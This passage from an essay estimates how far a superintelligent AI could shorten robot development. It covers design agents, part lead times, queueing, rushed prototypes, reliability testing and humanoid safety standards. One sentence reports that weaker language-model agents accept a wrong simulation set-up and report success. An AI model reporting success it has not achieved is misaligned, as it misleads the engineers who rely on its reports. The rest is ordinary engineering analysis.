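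A blind search could not have done this, because changing each of the 1,650 values in turn to find its effect on the strain would take 1,651 simulations. The agent read the results of each run, so it could see where the stent was straining and change that area. Yudkowsky expects a better mind to have this advantage of learning more from each trial.

The researchers also compared agents with Tosca, a commercial program for improving the shape of parts. On an example that comes with Tosca, agents built on four different language models beat the program in 9 of 12 runs. They also tested agents on a single ring of the stent, with more simulations allowed than there were values to adjust. There, a good Bayesian optimiser, which uses the results so far to pick the next trial, caught up with the agents. This fits the chip-etching contest, where algorithms did best at the fine adjustments.

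*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, a broader benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, with 473 separately graded items. Seven of the tasks concern mechanical systems, 13 structures and 18 control. A simulation or script checks each answer, which is much stricter than a multiple-choice exam. Even a perfect score would not show that the designs work when built.

The stent's improvement was also measured in simulation, and a person had to write the simulation's set-up. Weaker language models accept a wrong set-up and report success. For a robot finger, the set-up would include the friction in the tendon and the gap around the motor, and an agent with the wrong values would improve a simulated hand that doesn't match the real one. A much more capable AI would notice more of these mistakes, but it would still need to get those two values from a real tendon and housing.

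## How quickly can parts, tools and prototypes be made?

A designer who still needs two or three prototypes after running every useful simulation has to get parts for each one. In the invented 120-week project, building takes six weeks of every round, and the final tools take another twelve. Most of that is queue time, when the part waits for a machine, a person, a decision or a delivery. Very little is process time, when a person or machine is working on the part. An AI could remove some of the queues by itself, but shortening process time requires changing the part or the machine.

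### How fast each process could go

The table gives rough lead times for a small order from an ordinary outside supplier. They are based on general engineering practice rather than a survey. Suppliers differ a lot, and a shortage of magnets or gearboxes can lengthen any of these times.

| Process | Usual lead time | Process time | What sets the physical floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machining a bracket or housing | 1–3 weeks | Minutes to a day or more | How fast a cutter can remove metal without bending the part |
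| Cutting and hardening gears | 4–10 weeks | 1–2 days | Carbon soaking into hot steel, then grinding |
| Casting a metal housing in a ceramic mould | 3–8 weeks | Several days | Layers of the ceramic drying one after another |
| Injection moulding | 6–12 weeks for the mould | Under a minute a part | Cutting and polishing the mould, then cooling each part |
| Circuit boards with components | 1–3 weeks | 1–3 days | Pressing the layers together and plating copper |
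| Winding a custom motor | 4–10 weeks | About a day | Resin curing in an oven |
| 3D printing in metal | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 days | The number of layers |

The floor often depends on the design. A moulded plastic part has to cool before it is stiff enough to leave the mould, which takes

t = s² / (π²a) × ln(4/π × (T_melt − T_mould) / (T_out − T_mould)),

where s is the wall thickness, a is how fast heat spreads through the plastic (about 0.09 mm² per second) and T_out is the temperature at which the part can come out. With plastic at 240°C, a mould at 60°C and T_out at 90°C, a 2 mm wall needs 9 seconds and a 4 mm wall needs 37.

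Hardening a gear follows a similar rule. The gear maker heats the steel in carbon-rich gas, and at 925°C the hardened layer is about 0.64√t millimetres deep after t hours. Half a millimetre takes 37 minutes, and a full millimetre takes two and a half hours. A furnace at 980°C works almost twice as fast but distorts the gear more, so the gear then needs more grinding. A metal 3D printer builds a part 60 mm tall from 1,500 layers of 0.04 mm, which takes 12.5 hours at 30 seconds a layer.

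Different parts can go through these steps at the same time, so the minimum time for a whole set is the time its slowest part takes. Without casting, a team could in principle have the parts for a prototype forearm in two to four days.

Moulds take longer. Suppose the mould for a forearm shell needs 200 hours of cutting, spark erosion and polishing. A toolmaker working day and night would finish in a little over eight days, or sooner if the two halves were cut on different machines. Instrumental's figure for hard tools is 12 weeks, or 2,016 hours, so this work would take up only about a tenth of the time. Some of the rest goes on trial mouldings and corrections, but most of it is probably waiting.

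### Why parts wait

Rajan Suri, who founded a centre for fast manufacturing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures the calendar time from a customer's order to delivery along the slowest chain of steps. He says processing is often less than 1% of this time, according to The Fabricator, a metalworking magazine. *Welcome to Quick Response Manufacturing’s documentation!*, AMIA Systems' summary of one of his books, puts the share at 1 to 5%. These are a practitioner's estimates for firms that make many products in small numbers, and nobody seems to have measured the share for robot parts.

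Queueing theory explains how it can be so low. If jobs arrive at random at one machine and vary randomly in length, the average wait is

wait = job length × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the fraction of time the machine is busy.

| Time the machine is busy | Average wait, in job lengths | Process time as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 30% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% |

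Suri's figures match what the formula gives for machines that are busy 95 to 99% of the time. The match is partly luck, because parts in real shops also wait for paperwork and for the rest of their batch. But in the interview *Making time* (Insight on Business), Suri does blame a way of thinking about costs that keeps every machine and worker running at full capacity.

A shop can shorten its queue by buying more machines. If a shop that is busy 95% of the time adds a quarter to its capacity, it will be busy 76% of the time, and the average wait will fall from 19 job lengths to about three. A shop can also shorten the wait for urgent jobs by letting them go first. If they take up 5% of a machine's time, they wait about one job length on average, even though the machine is still busy 95% of the time. The benefit shrinks slowly as more jobs become urgent, and disappears when all of them are.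 Prototypes are a small share of any toolshop's work, so a robot company that pays enough can jump most queues without anybody building a new machine. A country that wants moulds for a million robots a month can't count on doing the same, because those moulds might fill the toolshops.

In *Q & A*, Suri says that companies using his method have cut lead times by 80 to 90%. He invented the method, so he has reason to praise it. But a 90% cut is physically possible when processing takes up 1% of the lead time, and nine tenths of the remaining time would still be waiting.

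### Which waits an AI could remove

The order in this table is invented. It is for one machined housing with a hard oxide coating, which a different shop applies.

| Step | Days | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting quotes and approving the order | 4 | An AI that prices the part and has authority to buy |
| Answering questions about the drawing | 2 | An AI that replies at once |
| Waiting for a machine | 9 | Priority, or more machines and operators |
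| Machining and inspection | 1 | A simpler part, or a faster machine |
| Coating at the other shop | 3 | A coating line in the same building |
| Shipping | 2 | A nearby supplier |

An AI that only does the office work cuts the 21 days to 15. Priority at the machine shop might cut the nine days of waiting to one, bringing the total to seven days. Reaching three days would require a nearby supplier that does its own coating.

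Besides answering emails, an AI could look for idle machines at hundreds of shops or redesign a bracket so that it needs no coating. Suri counts the time spent approving engineering changes as lead time, and an AI could check most changes immediately. Set-up, polishing and inspection still require manual work, and an AI could at most coach less experienced workers through them.

A June 2026 SoTA Letters essay sorts a robotics laboratory's work into slow physical activities and fast digital ones. It draws on the writer Ray Kurzweil's idea that fields advance fastest when their work is digital and when each generation of a product helps build the next.

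| Activity | Where the essay puts it |
|---|---|
| Hardware design | Mostly slow, but AI agents are starting to design parts as code |
| Setting up and repairing robots | Slow, and likely to stay so |
| Training models | Fast, but limited by data, computing power and know-how |
| Collecting data | Slow, because people steer the robots in real time |
| Improving trained models by trial and error on robots | Slow, and about to become the main limit |

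The founders describe waiting two weeks for a replacement motor because the seller was out of stock. A planner who expected motors to burn out would have kept spares. Repair time is harder to avoid through planning, because a robot has hundreds of parts and most single failures stop it. If 300 parts each fail once in 10,000 hours on average, the robot stops about every 33 hours. Prototypes therefore spend a good deal of their test time being repaired. A superintelligent engineer would shorten repairs by finding faults faster and designing parts that can be swapped in minutes.

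The essay also claims that a better robot doesn't help to build the next one. This is true of a laboratory arm that folds towels, but a robot that loads a milling machine at night does help to make parts for its successor. Forethought's estimates depend on robots that do this second kind of work. The founders are building a fleet of robots that other teams can test software on, so they have a reason to stress how hard hardware is to work with. Still, most of what they describe is ordinary laboratory experience.

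In the invented project, getting parts in three days and assembling them in two would cut each build from six weeks to one. With instant design, five rounds would then take 55 weeks instead of 80, and two rounds would take 40 instead of 50. If priority and night shifts also cut final tooling from 12 weeks to four, the totals would fall to 47 and 32 weeks. Testing would then take most of the time.

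### Prototypes in a hurry

The best-known rushed prototype is the XP-80, an American jet fighter that Lockheed built in 1943. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history Army Air Force awards first operational jet fighter* says that a team under Clarence "Kelly" Johnson delivered it 143 days after starting the design, which matches the dates in *F 80 Shooting Star*, 26 June and 16 November. It first flew on 8 January 1944, 196 days after the start. According to *Lockheed P-80 Shooting Star*, the team had a full-size wooden mock-up by day 19 and a finished aircraft by day 139.

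Lockheed saved time on paperwork as well as fabrication. According to Plane & Pilot, the government contract arrived about four months after construction began, and design and production went on at the same time. The British had already done the slowest part of the work, developing the engine that the team used, although the first engine was wrecked when loose material got into it during its first run on the aircraft.

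The 143 days produced one aircraft that could fly. A larger version with an American engine took another 132 days and reached the test airfield in June 1944, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The Army had already ordered 13 more aircraft in March to speed up service testing. Fuel-pump failures killed Lockheed's chief test pilot in October 1944 and the fighter ace Richard Bong in August 1945. The war ended more than two years after the design began, before any P-80 saw combat.

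The P-51 Mustang is a similar case. By the usual account, North American Aviation signed the contract on 29 May 1940 and rolled out the prototype 103 days later, on 9 September, though many histories say 102 days. The prototype had no engine yet and stood on wheels borrowed from a trainer. It first flew on 26 October, 150 days after the contract, so the rollout figure leaves out almost a third of the time it took to get a working aircraft.

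In a smaller, more recent example, the Chinese carmaker Chery found in October 2023 that its Omoda 5, designed for smooth Chinese roads, handled badly on European ones. Mwanaspoti's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that Chery called engineers and suppliers to a test track, planned the changes over a weekend and six weeks later began shipping cars with new steering, brakes, traction control, vibration dampers and tyres. The engineer in charge thought a Western company would have needed well over a year. But Chery was changing familiar parts on an existing car, and it kept the same body, engine and factory.

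### Robot parts in three days

Robot makers in Shenzhen can get prototype parts nearly as fast as is physically possible. 翁 (2026), in *科技观察｜人形机器人奔向“量产元年”，硬件研发的卡点如何被填上*, describes the customers of JLC, a local company that makes circuit boards, machined parts and 3D prints in quantities as small as one. A team can get the key parts of a robot hand in three days. One hand maker orders every few days and sometimes gets a sample within a day. A company developing control modules for humanoids designs, makes and tests a new version every one to two weeks.

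JLC reports equally short times for whole robots. One team took a two-legged robot from concept to steady running in about 120 days. Another company says it designed and trained a humanoid and put it to work in chip factories and power plants within 25 days, which is hard to believe unless it reused a lot of existing hardware. JLC chose all these examples, and the article gives no running hours for either robot. The examples also cover the three quickest processes in the table, while a new custom gear or motor might still take weeks.

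Having test sites and suppliers nearby helps robot makers work faster. In *How long does it take to build a robot in China?* (Li, 2026), an engineer at the robot maker EngineAI describes changing an algorithm in the morning, driving 25 minutes to test it on a robot, and revising it that afternoon. More than 200 robotics companies are in the same 10-kilometre strip. The engineer's example is about software, but suppliers there are also close. In *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Global Times, 2026), one company says it can buy about 80% of its core components, and find the factories that make them, within 10 kilometres.

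It is unclear how much faster Shenzhen is than other places. A researcher at a Shenzhen institute says in JawaPos' *Shenzhen Mampu Bangun Robot dalam 30 Menit* (2026) that going from idea to mass production can take five to ten times longer in the United States. Shenzhen Government Online quotes someone saying that work that takes six months to a year elsewhere takes one to two weeks there, which would be 13 to 52 times faster. Both are promotional claims without data. A company that ships every part across an ocean could easily take five times as long to make a prototype, but a fivefold difference seems unlikely for moulds and life tests.

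### Cars in two years

Chinese carmakers give a better idea of how far a whole development programme can shrink, because they sell millions of cars and many analysts have compared them with Western rivals. Caixin Global's *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches* (2026) puts their development cycle at about 20 months in 2025, half the traditional 40. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* gives 24 months for the new electric-car makers and 40 to 50 for older companies. Renault developed its electric Twingo in China in 21 months, according to NDTV's syndicated report *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*, which also cites an estimate that AI could make 18 months the norm.

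McKinsey estimates that changes to testing and development save 9 to 11 months, separating software from hardware saves 3 to 10, making more parts in-house and managing suppliers closely saves 3 to 4, and better tooling saves 1 to 4. With two smaller items, the total is 18 to 35 months, but the actual gap is 16 to 26, so some of the savings must overlap. Tooling contributes little, partly because carmakers everywhere already order it as early as they are willing to risk.

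Much of the rest comes from more hours of work and fewer handovers. A Chery engineer told Reuters that employees of Chinese carmakers often work six 12-hour days a week, or 72 hours, against 40 in a normal Western week. The longer week alone would cut a 40-month project to 22 months if the project were entirely office work. Zeekr, a brand of the carmaker Geely, also passes work between China and Sweden to get up to 20 hours of development a day. Its project manager estimated that going back to working in sequence would double or triple the time. A superintelligence working in many copies would have all of these advantages and never need to hand work over between time zones.

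Some of the testing they skip was probably worthless. An engineer who used to work for a Volkswagen supplier told Reuters that changing the colour of the trees in a navigation system required 75,000 kilometres of road tests, 25,000 for each of three markets. The result was almost certain in advance, so the tests gave almost no information.

Other cuts were riskier. McKinsey says Chinese companies do 65% of their testing in simulation, compared with 40 to 50% elsewhere. China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) describes a company that ran 2,000 of its 10,000 door-handle tests on real handles and simulated the rest. In the same article, a professor at Tongji University blames rust in rushed models on skipped humidity and corrosion tests. Chinese cars do well in European crash tests, but those tests use new cars, so they don't measure durability, which Toyota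 staff raised concerns about after working with BYD, China's largest carmaker. Toyota usually builds six prototype versions of a model and drives them for tens of thousands of miles.

Some Chinese companies now want to develop a car in 12 months. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) reports that this schedule can leave a supplier three or four months to develop and check its parts. Wang Xianbin of Gasgoo's research institute says that when a team has cut everything else and is still late, it can only cut verification.

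In October 2026 the government proposed rules that would require at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability testing for each new model, plus at least a year of testing in different weather, covering two winters and a summer. One car driving 1,000 kilometres a day would cover the distance in a month. The weather testing takes longer, though the draft accepts climate chambers and off-season tests if the results are as good as those from road tests. A team could get two winters and a summer in about seven months by driving in northern China in January, Australia in February and New Zealand in July. Without such a shortcut, weather testing would fill a company's entire 12-month schedule, leaving no time to build a car first.

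## Why does proving reliability take so long, and what shortens it?

The hypothetical 120-week project ends with 18 weeks of endurance testing. A superintelligent designer might get every part made in days, but somebody would still have to show that the robot lasts. Testing more robots at once can save time if failures come at random, but it helps much less if parts wear out, unless the team already knows how those parts wear.

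### Random failures

Some failures, such as a dead chip or a connector knocked loose, are about as likely in a robot's first week as in its hundredth. Engineers describe how often they happen with the mean time between failures (MTBF), which the standards body ASTM defines as the average time to failure for a repairable item.

Suppose a team runs some robots for a total of T hours and none of them fails. If the MTBF were m, the chance of such a clean run would be e^(−T/m). To claim with confidence C that the MTBF is at least m, the team has to run until that chance drops to 1 − C, so

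T = −ln(1 − C) × m.

For an MTBF of 5,000 hours and 90% confidence, T is 2.3 × 5,000, or about 11,500 hours. The team can divide these hours among any number of robots. One robot would need 16 months, while 100 robots would need less than five days.

A 5,000-hour MTBF is a demanding target for a robot with hundreds of parts. If any of 300 parts can stop the robot, each needs an MTBF of 1.5 million hours. The team can test all the parts together, because 11,500 robot-hours add up to about 3.5 million part-hours.

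One failure during the test raises the time needed for the same claim from 11,500 hours to about 19,400, and a second raises it to 26,600. A robot that only just meets the target has a 10% chance of completing the 11,500 hours without a failure. The chance is 32% for a robot with twice the required MTBF and 79% for one with ten times. JMP's *Reliability Demonstration Test Planning*, a webinar from a maker of statistics software, also recommends these tests mainly for products that are much better than they need to be. So a better designer would shorten this stage mostly by producing robots that pass at the first attempt.

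### Wear

Gears, seals and cables fail more often as they age. Engineers usually describe this with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts still working after t hours is

R(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β).

Here η is the age by which 63% of the parts have failed, and β describes how closely the failures bunch together. If β is 1, failures are random and the formula for clean runs above applies. If β is 3 or 4, few parts fail early and most of them fail within a fairly short period. If n parts all survive for t hours, the team can claim a life of at least η when

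n (t/η)^β = −ln(1 − C).

Suppose a finger joint must have an η of 20,000 hours, which is nearly eight years of ten-hour shifts on weekdays. The table gives the number of joints that must all survive testing to show this with 90% confidence.

| Length of test (hours) | Weeks, running day and night | Joints if β = 3 | Joints if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 119 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 19 | 37 |
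| 5,000 | 30 | 148 | 590 |
| 2,000 | 12 | about 2,300 | about 23,000 |

Cutting the test from 10,000 hours to 2,000 takes about 120 times as many joints if β is 3. If β is 4, the short test needs ten times as many joints as that. A team that tests 2,300 joints for 2,000 hours and assumes β is 3 when it is actually 4 has shown a life of only about 11,200 hours, not 20,000.

ReliaSoft's *Design of Reliability Tests*, a help page for engineering software, warns that a test without failures can't reveal that the assumed failure behaviour is wrong. To measure β directly, engineers have to run parts until they fail, which takes the time that the short test was supposed to save. Records from similar parts can give a good estimate of β, so a new version of a familiar gear is much easier to test quickly than a new kind of tendon.

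Testing thousands of copies of a part takes fewer machines when each machine contains many of them. A hand like the Shadow Hand has 20 motors, so 2,300 finger drives can be tested in 115 hands. But the drives in one forearm are exposed to the same heat and dirt, so testing 20 in the same hand gives less evidence than 20 separate trials.

### Making parts age faster

ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* distinguishes two ways to speed up a life test: using the part more often than a customer would, and stressing it harder.

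Using a part more often is the safer way to shorten a test. A robot that closes its finger every ten seconds during a ten-hour shift does so 3,600 times a day, or 4.5 million times in five years of weekdays. A rig that closes the finger once a second, around the clock and at the normal load, reaches that total in 52 days. The finger has less time to cool between closures, so the rig may need a fan to keep it at a realistic temperature.

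Stressing the part harder saves more time, but engineers then need a rule to convert the result back to normal use. Govan's *Accelerated Life Testing* describes this conversion as the core of the method. The table gives three common rules with invented examples.

| What ages the part | How many times faster it ages in the test | Example | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, in grease, rubber and wire insulation (Arrhenius) | e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)) | 90°C instead of 50°C, with E = 0.7 | 16 |
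| Warming and cooling, in solder joints (Coffin–Manson) | (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)^q | Swings of 120°C instead of 30°C, with q = 2 | 16 |
| Load, in ball bearings | (P_test / P_use)³ | Twice the load | 8 |

In the Arrhenius rule, T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy, in electronvolts, needed to start the ageing reaction. The rule assumes that a part's life is inversely proportional to the speed of the reaction, according to Auburn University's course notes. *A Fundamental Overview of Accelerated Testing Analytical Models* covers the Arrhenius and Coffin–Manson rules, along with others for humidity and voltage.

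The speed-up depends heavily on the exponents. If E is 0.7, 23 days in the oven simulate a year of use. If E is 0.5, the speed-up drops from 16 times to 7, and the same 23 days simulate less than half a year. The bearing rule is more dependable because engineers have used it for decades, but it fails at very high loads, where the balls start to dent the steel.

If every part of a forearm followed the bearing rule, 19 forearms at double load could complete the 10,000-hour test in about seven and a half weeks instead of 60. But seals, cables and grease age in different ways, so each needs a separate test. The tests can run at the same time, so the whole stage lasts as long as the slowest one. The slowest will probably be the test for the kind of ageing that engineers understand least, because they can't safely speed it up by much.

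### When the harder test is misleading

Too much stress in a test can cause failures that would never happen in use. A plastic gear may soften in a test at 90°C when the forearm it belongs to never gets above 50°C in use, and the team could spend weeks redesigning a gear that was fine.

A harsh test can also hide real failures. Heat drives out moisture, so a hot test may miss corrosion. Running gears faster thickens the oil film between the teeth, so a fast test may show less wear than slow, jerky work would. Bearings can wear when they rock back and forth by tiny angles, as they do when a robot stands still and keeps correcting its balance. A rig that swings the joint through its full range keeps spreading the grease, so it doesn't produce this wear.

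A hot test speeds up some failure modes more than others. Suppose a motor's insulation would last 40,000 hours in use and a tendon 10,000, and the test ages the insulation 16 times as fast but the tendon only twice as fast. In the test, the insulation fails after 2,500 hours and the tendon after 5,000. A team that stops at the first failure will improve the insulation, even though the tendon fails first in customers' robots.

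As a precaution, engineers can test at several stress levels and cut open the failed parts. If the cracks start in the same place at every level, the test is probably speeding up a single process. Testing at several levels adds time because the lowest level, which is the most informative, is also the slowest.

Some engineers raise the heat, load or vibration until something breaks, without translating the results to normal use. This finds weak points quickly, so it is useful in the early rounds. ReliaSoft notes that such tests don't measure reliability in normal use.

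### What a superintelligence could add

A superintelligence could learn more about how parts wear from the huge amount of data that factories, airlines and repair shops have on broken gears and bearings, much of which nobody has analysed together. Better estimates of β and the stress exponents would allow shorter and harsher tests, but someone would still have to check the estimates on the new part.

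It could also detect damage long before a part fails. Suppose a gear is worn out once it loses 0.1 mm, and it has lost 0.005 mm after 500 hours of testing. If wear is steady, the gear will last 10,000 hours, and the team knows this after three weeks. Engine makers already measure much smaller losses by making a thin layer of the metal slightly radioactive and tracking the debris in the oil.

The prediction depends on the shape of the wear curve. If metal loss grows with time to the power of 1.2 instead of in proportion to time, the gear will last only about 6,100 hours. An AI with a good theory of wear might tell the two curves apart early by examining the surface as well as measuring how much metal has gone. Some parts can still fail with little warning, because a fatigue crack can stay too small to find for most of a gear's life.

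Design margins protect the robot and also shorten testing, though they make its joints heavier. A bearing that carries half its design load in service lasts eight times as long as it would at full load, so testing it at full load wears it out eight times as fast without abnormal stress.

The designer's predictions can replace some of the test hours if people have good reason to believe them. According to a December 2025 post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, people's confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

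For example, suppose a robot's MTBF is either 50,000 hours or, because of a hidden fault, only 1,000. An inspector who thinks the two equally likely needs about 4,000 hours of testing without a failure to become 98% sure that the design is good. An inspector who is already 95% sure needs only about 1,000. A superintelligence could gain that initial confidence through a record of correct predictions about other machines, but it would have little record with robots when it designed its first one.

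### Very rare failures

Testing becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight-control computers, whose chance of failure must be around one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The average time to a failure would then be ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli added that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

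Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.26% after the third, but was still 0.08% after the sixth. Each remaining fault is rarer than the last, so it takes longer to find. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough, and finding the last fault would take 340,000 years.

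Proving reliability takes less time for functions that a machine seldom uses. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of only 16 days. They thought this was little help for flight-control computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but robots have some seldom-used functions, such as emergency stops. If an emergency stop should fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, a team can show this at 90% confidence with 23,000 stops without a failure. At ten seconds each, that takes less than three days.

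Other researchers also expect limited success in proving software reliable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. A superintelligence might avoid some testing by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, as engineers already do for a few small critical programs. This seems harder for a neural network that has to recognise a child behind a sofa, because nobody can write down exactly what it should recognise.

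*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for clean runs to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so the fleet could show that it matches the human crash rate in a month if it had no crashes.

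How long the proof takes depends on the size of the fleet. 10,000 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. At that speed, human driving causes one death per 3.7 million hours. A million humanoids that were as dangerous per hour and worked 5,000 hours a year would kill more than 1,300 people a year. People would probably demand something much safer, perhaps one death in 100 million hours, and showing that takes 300 million robot-hours without a death. A hundred robots running around the clock would need over 340 years, and a million would need less than two weeks. So a big fleet could provide the proof very quickly, but only after somebody had built it and let it work among people.

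### Time that comes from rules

Physics and statistics set most of the times above. Rules add time too, but governments can waive them, as the US and China do in the special zones of the scenario *AI 2027*.

Balancing robots don't yet have a safety standard of their own. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safe, but it can make a two-legged robot fall over. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, says some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds. Robot makers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

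According to a 2025 proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, no existing standard fully covered balancing robots. The one for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots leaves out factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a new standard for them, ISO 25785-1. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who runs standards development at the American trade association A3, called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard.

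The June 2026 version of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is still a committee draft. It applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it won't cover homes. A second part will deal with fitting the robots into particular workplaces.

In Europe, new machinery rules are arriving before the standards for humanoid robots. *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), from France's workplace-safety institute INRS, confirms that a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that looked at five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a Chinese draft plan that aims to formulate its standards by 2028.

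Companies can sell robots without waiting for the missing standard. Agility Robotics, an American company, says on its product page *beyond the hype* that a government-recognised test laboratory has approved its two-legged robot Digit for use on a customer's production line. Agility built Digit to existing standards for machines and industrial robots. But according to the Mint report, Digits at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas enclosure. Jonathan Hurst of Agility told Stacker that insurers need an agreed standard to understand the risk, and that household humanoids are more than ten years away. Agility is helping to write the standard, so it has an interest in presenting it as important, but an insurer without one would have reason to charge more or refuse coverage.

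Much of the three years is time between meetings. The group met in Boston in July 2025, in Barcelona in October and in Seoul early in 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the group, says that smaller teams refine the text between meetings, and that a committee review, a wider ISO vote and final approval follow. An AI could draft the text and answer comments within hours, but the members would still have to agree. They would agree more easily if they had data on how balancing robots fall and whom they hit, which has to come from running robots.

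Waiving the rules would save the time spent on approval, but gears would take just as long to wear out. A government in a hurry can use robots that haven't been tested for long, but it will then find out how long the gears last only by using them.

### Using robots before the proof is complete

Robots also accumulate hours at work. If 100 robots each work 50 hours a week, they reach the 11,500 hours in the first example in just over two weeks. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year. But Xinhua reports more than 400 Chinese models, so that half-year's output averages about 100 robots per model. Hours on one model are weak evidence about another with different gears, so a country that wanted to prove reliability quickly would do better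 to concentrate on a few designs.

Early use helps with wear only if some robots have always run for more hours than the rest. Suppose a company runs 20 robots in its laboratory for 168 hours a week and starts selling after 12 weeks, when each has passed 2,000 hours. Customers' robots work 50 hours a week, so they take about 40 weeks to reach 2,000 hours. By then the laboratory robots have run for more than 8,700 hours. The company usually sees each wear fault months before its customers do, so it has time to prepare a replacement part.

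This overlap keeps most of the endurance test from delaying sales, but the risk grows with the speed of production. If a tendon starts failing at 5,000 hours, the laboratory finds out in week 30, 18 weeks after sales began. A company making 100 robots a week then has to repair 1,800. One making a million a month, as in *AI 2027*, has to repair about four million. The faster the factories run, the more it is worth spending on testing before sales begin, and on designs whose worn parts anybody can replace in a few minutes.

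That approach works for a tendon, because a broken one only stops the robot. It is much harder to justify for a knee, whose failure can drop a 90-kilogram machine on somebody. Companies therefore try to make failures harmless before they can show that failures are rare. Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that its two-legged robot folds in on itself if it can't recover its balance. Dexmate puts the battery in a wheeled base so that its robot doesn't fall. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, combines wheels with light arms that give way on contact. A human operator controls each of its robots while the AI learns the job, typically within a month.

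An operator can correct a robot's bad grip but can't stop its gears from wearing. Embodied AI says one of its earlier robots reached 98% reliability at handling cables, or one failure in 50 attempts, where the customer wanted 90%. That figure measures the robot's skill, not how long it lasts.

Agility's experience suggests that early use can improve safety if the first sites are easy to control. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit's only formal safety system was a remote emergency stop, and the company learned a lot from early sites such as Amazon in 2023. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonie Wise of Agility said that no humanoid could yet work safely alongside people without a barrier.

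The evidence is thinnest on removing the barrier. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects it to be removed within 18 months, although the standards aren't ready. He points out that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. Erikk Cass of iMerit told him that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from such cases. iMerit sells data services, so his estimate may be inflated in its favor.

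Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects in which developers, insurers, governments and customers share the liability, and rules that change as results come in. Robots could start behind barriers, then work near trained workers, and be allowed near the public only after millions of hours of operation. A superintelligence could analyse each incident within minutes and send every robot a software fix the same day. But each fix changes the robot, so some of the hours already collected no longer count as evidence about the updated version.

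## What do robot makers learn only by running and mass-producing their machines?

Putting robots to work shows their makers which of many possible faults actually stop the machines. Volume production then reveals faults too rare to appear in any prototype. Better thinking could have caught some of these faults in advance, and the records of Figure, Tesla and Unitree help show which.

### Figure's forearm

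At the BMW plant, the Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and set them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Each car needed three parts, the robot had to place them to within 5 millimetres, and the cycle could take at most 84 seconds. Figure reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars.

The 1,250 hours of running time work out to 150 seconds for each of the 30,000 cars, nearly twice the allowed cycle time. Some of that time probably went on waiting, stops and early trials. Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct loads and no human interventions in a shift, but published neither result. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles, so a robot that only just met the 99% target would still get about four loads wrong.

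Figure doesn't say exactly what broke in the forearm. Its redesign points to the circuit board and to the cables that moved with the wrist. A cable that bends again and again cracks strand by strand. When a strand of diameter d bends around a curve of radius R, its outer surface stretches by about

ε = d / 2R.

A 0.1 mm copper strand stretches by 0.5% when bent to a 10 mm radius and by 0.17% at 30 mm. Copper's life in bending falls at least with the square of the stretch, so the tighter bend gives the strand at most a ninth of the life. A partly broken cable may lose contact only in some wrist positions, which can look like a software fault. Solder joints on the circuit board also crack as it warms and cools.

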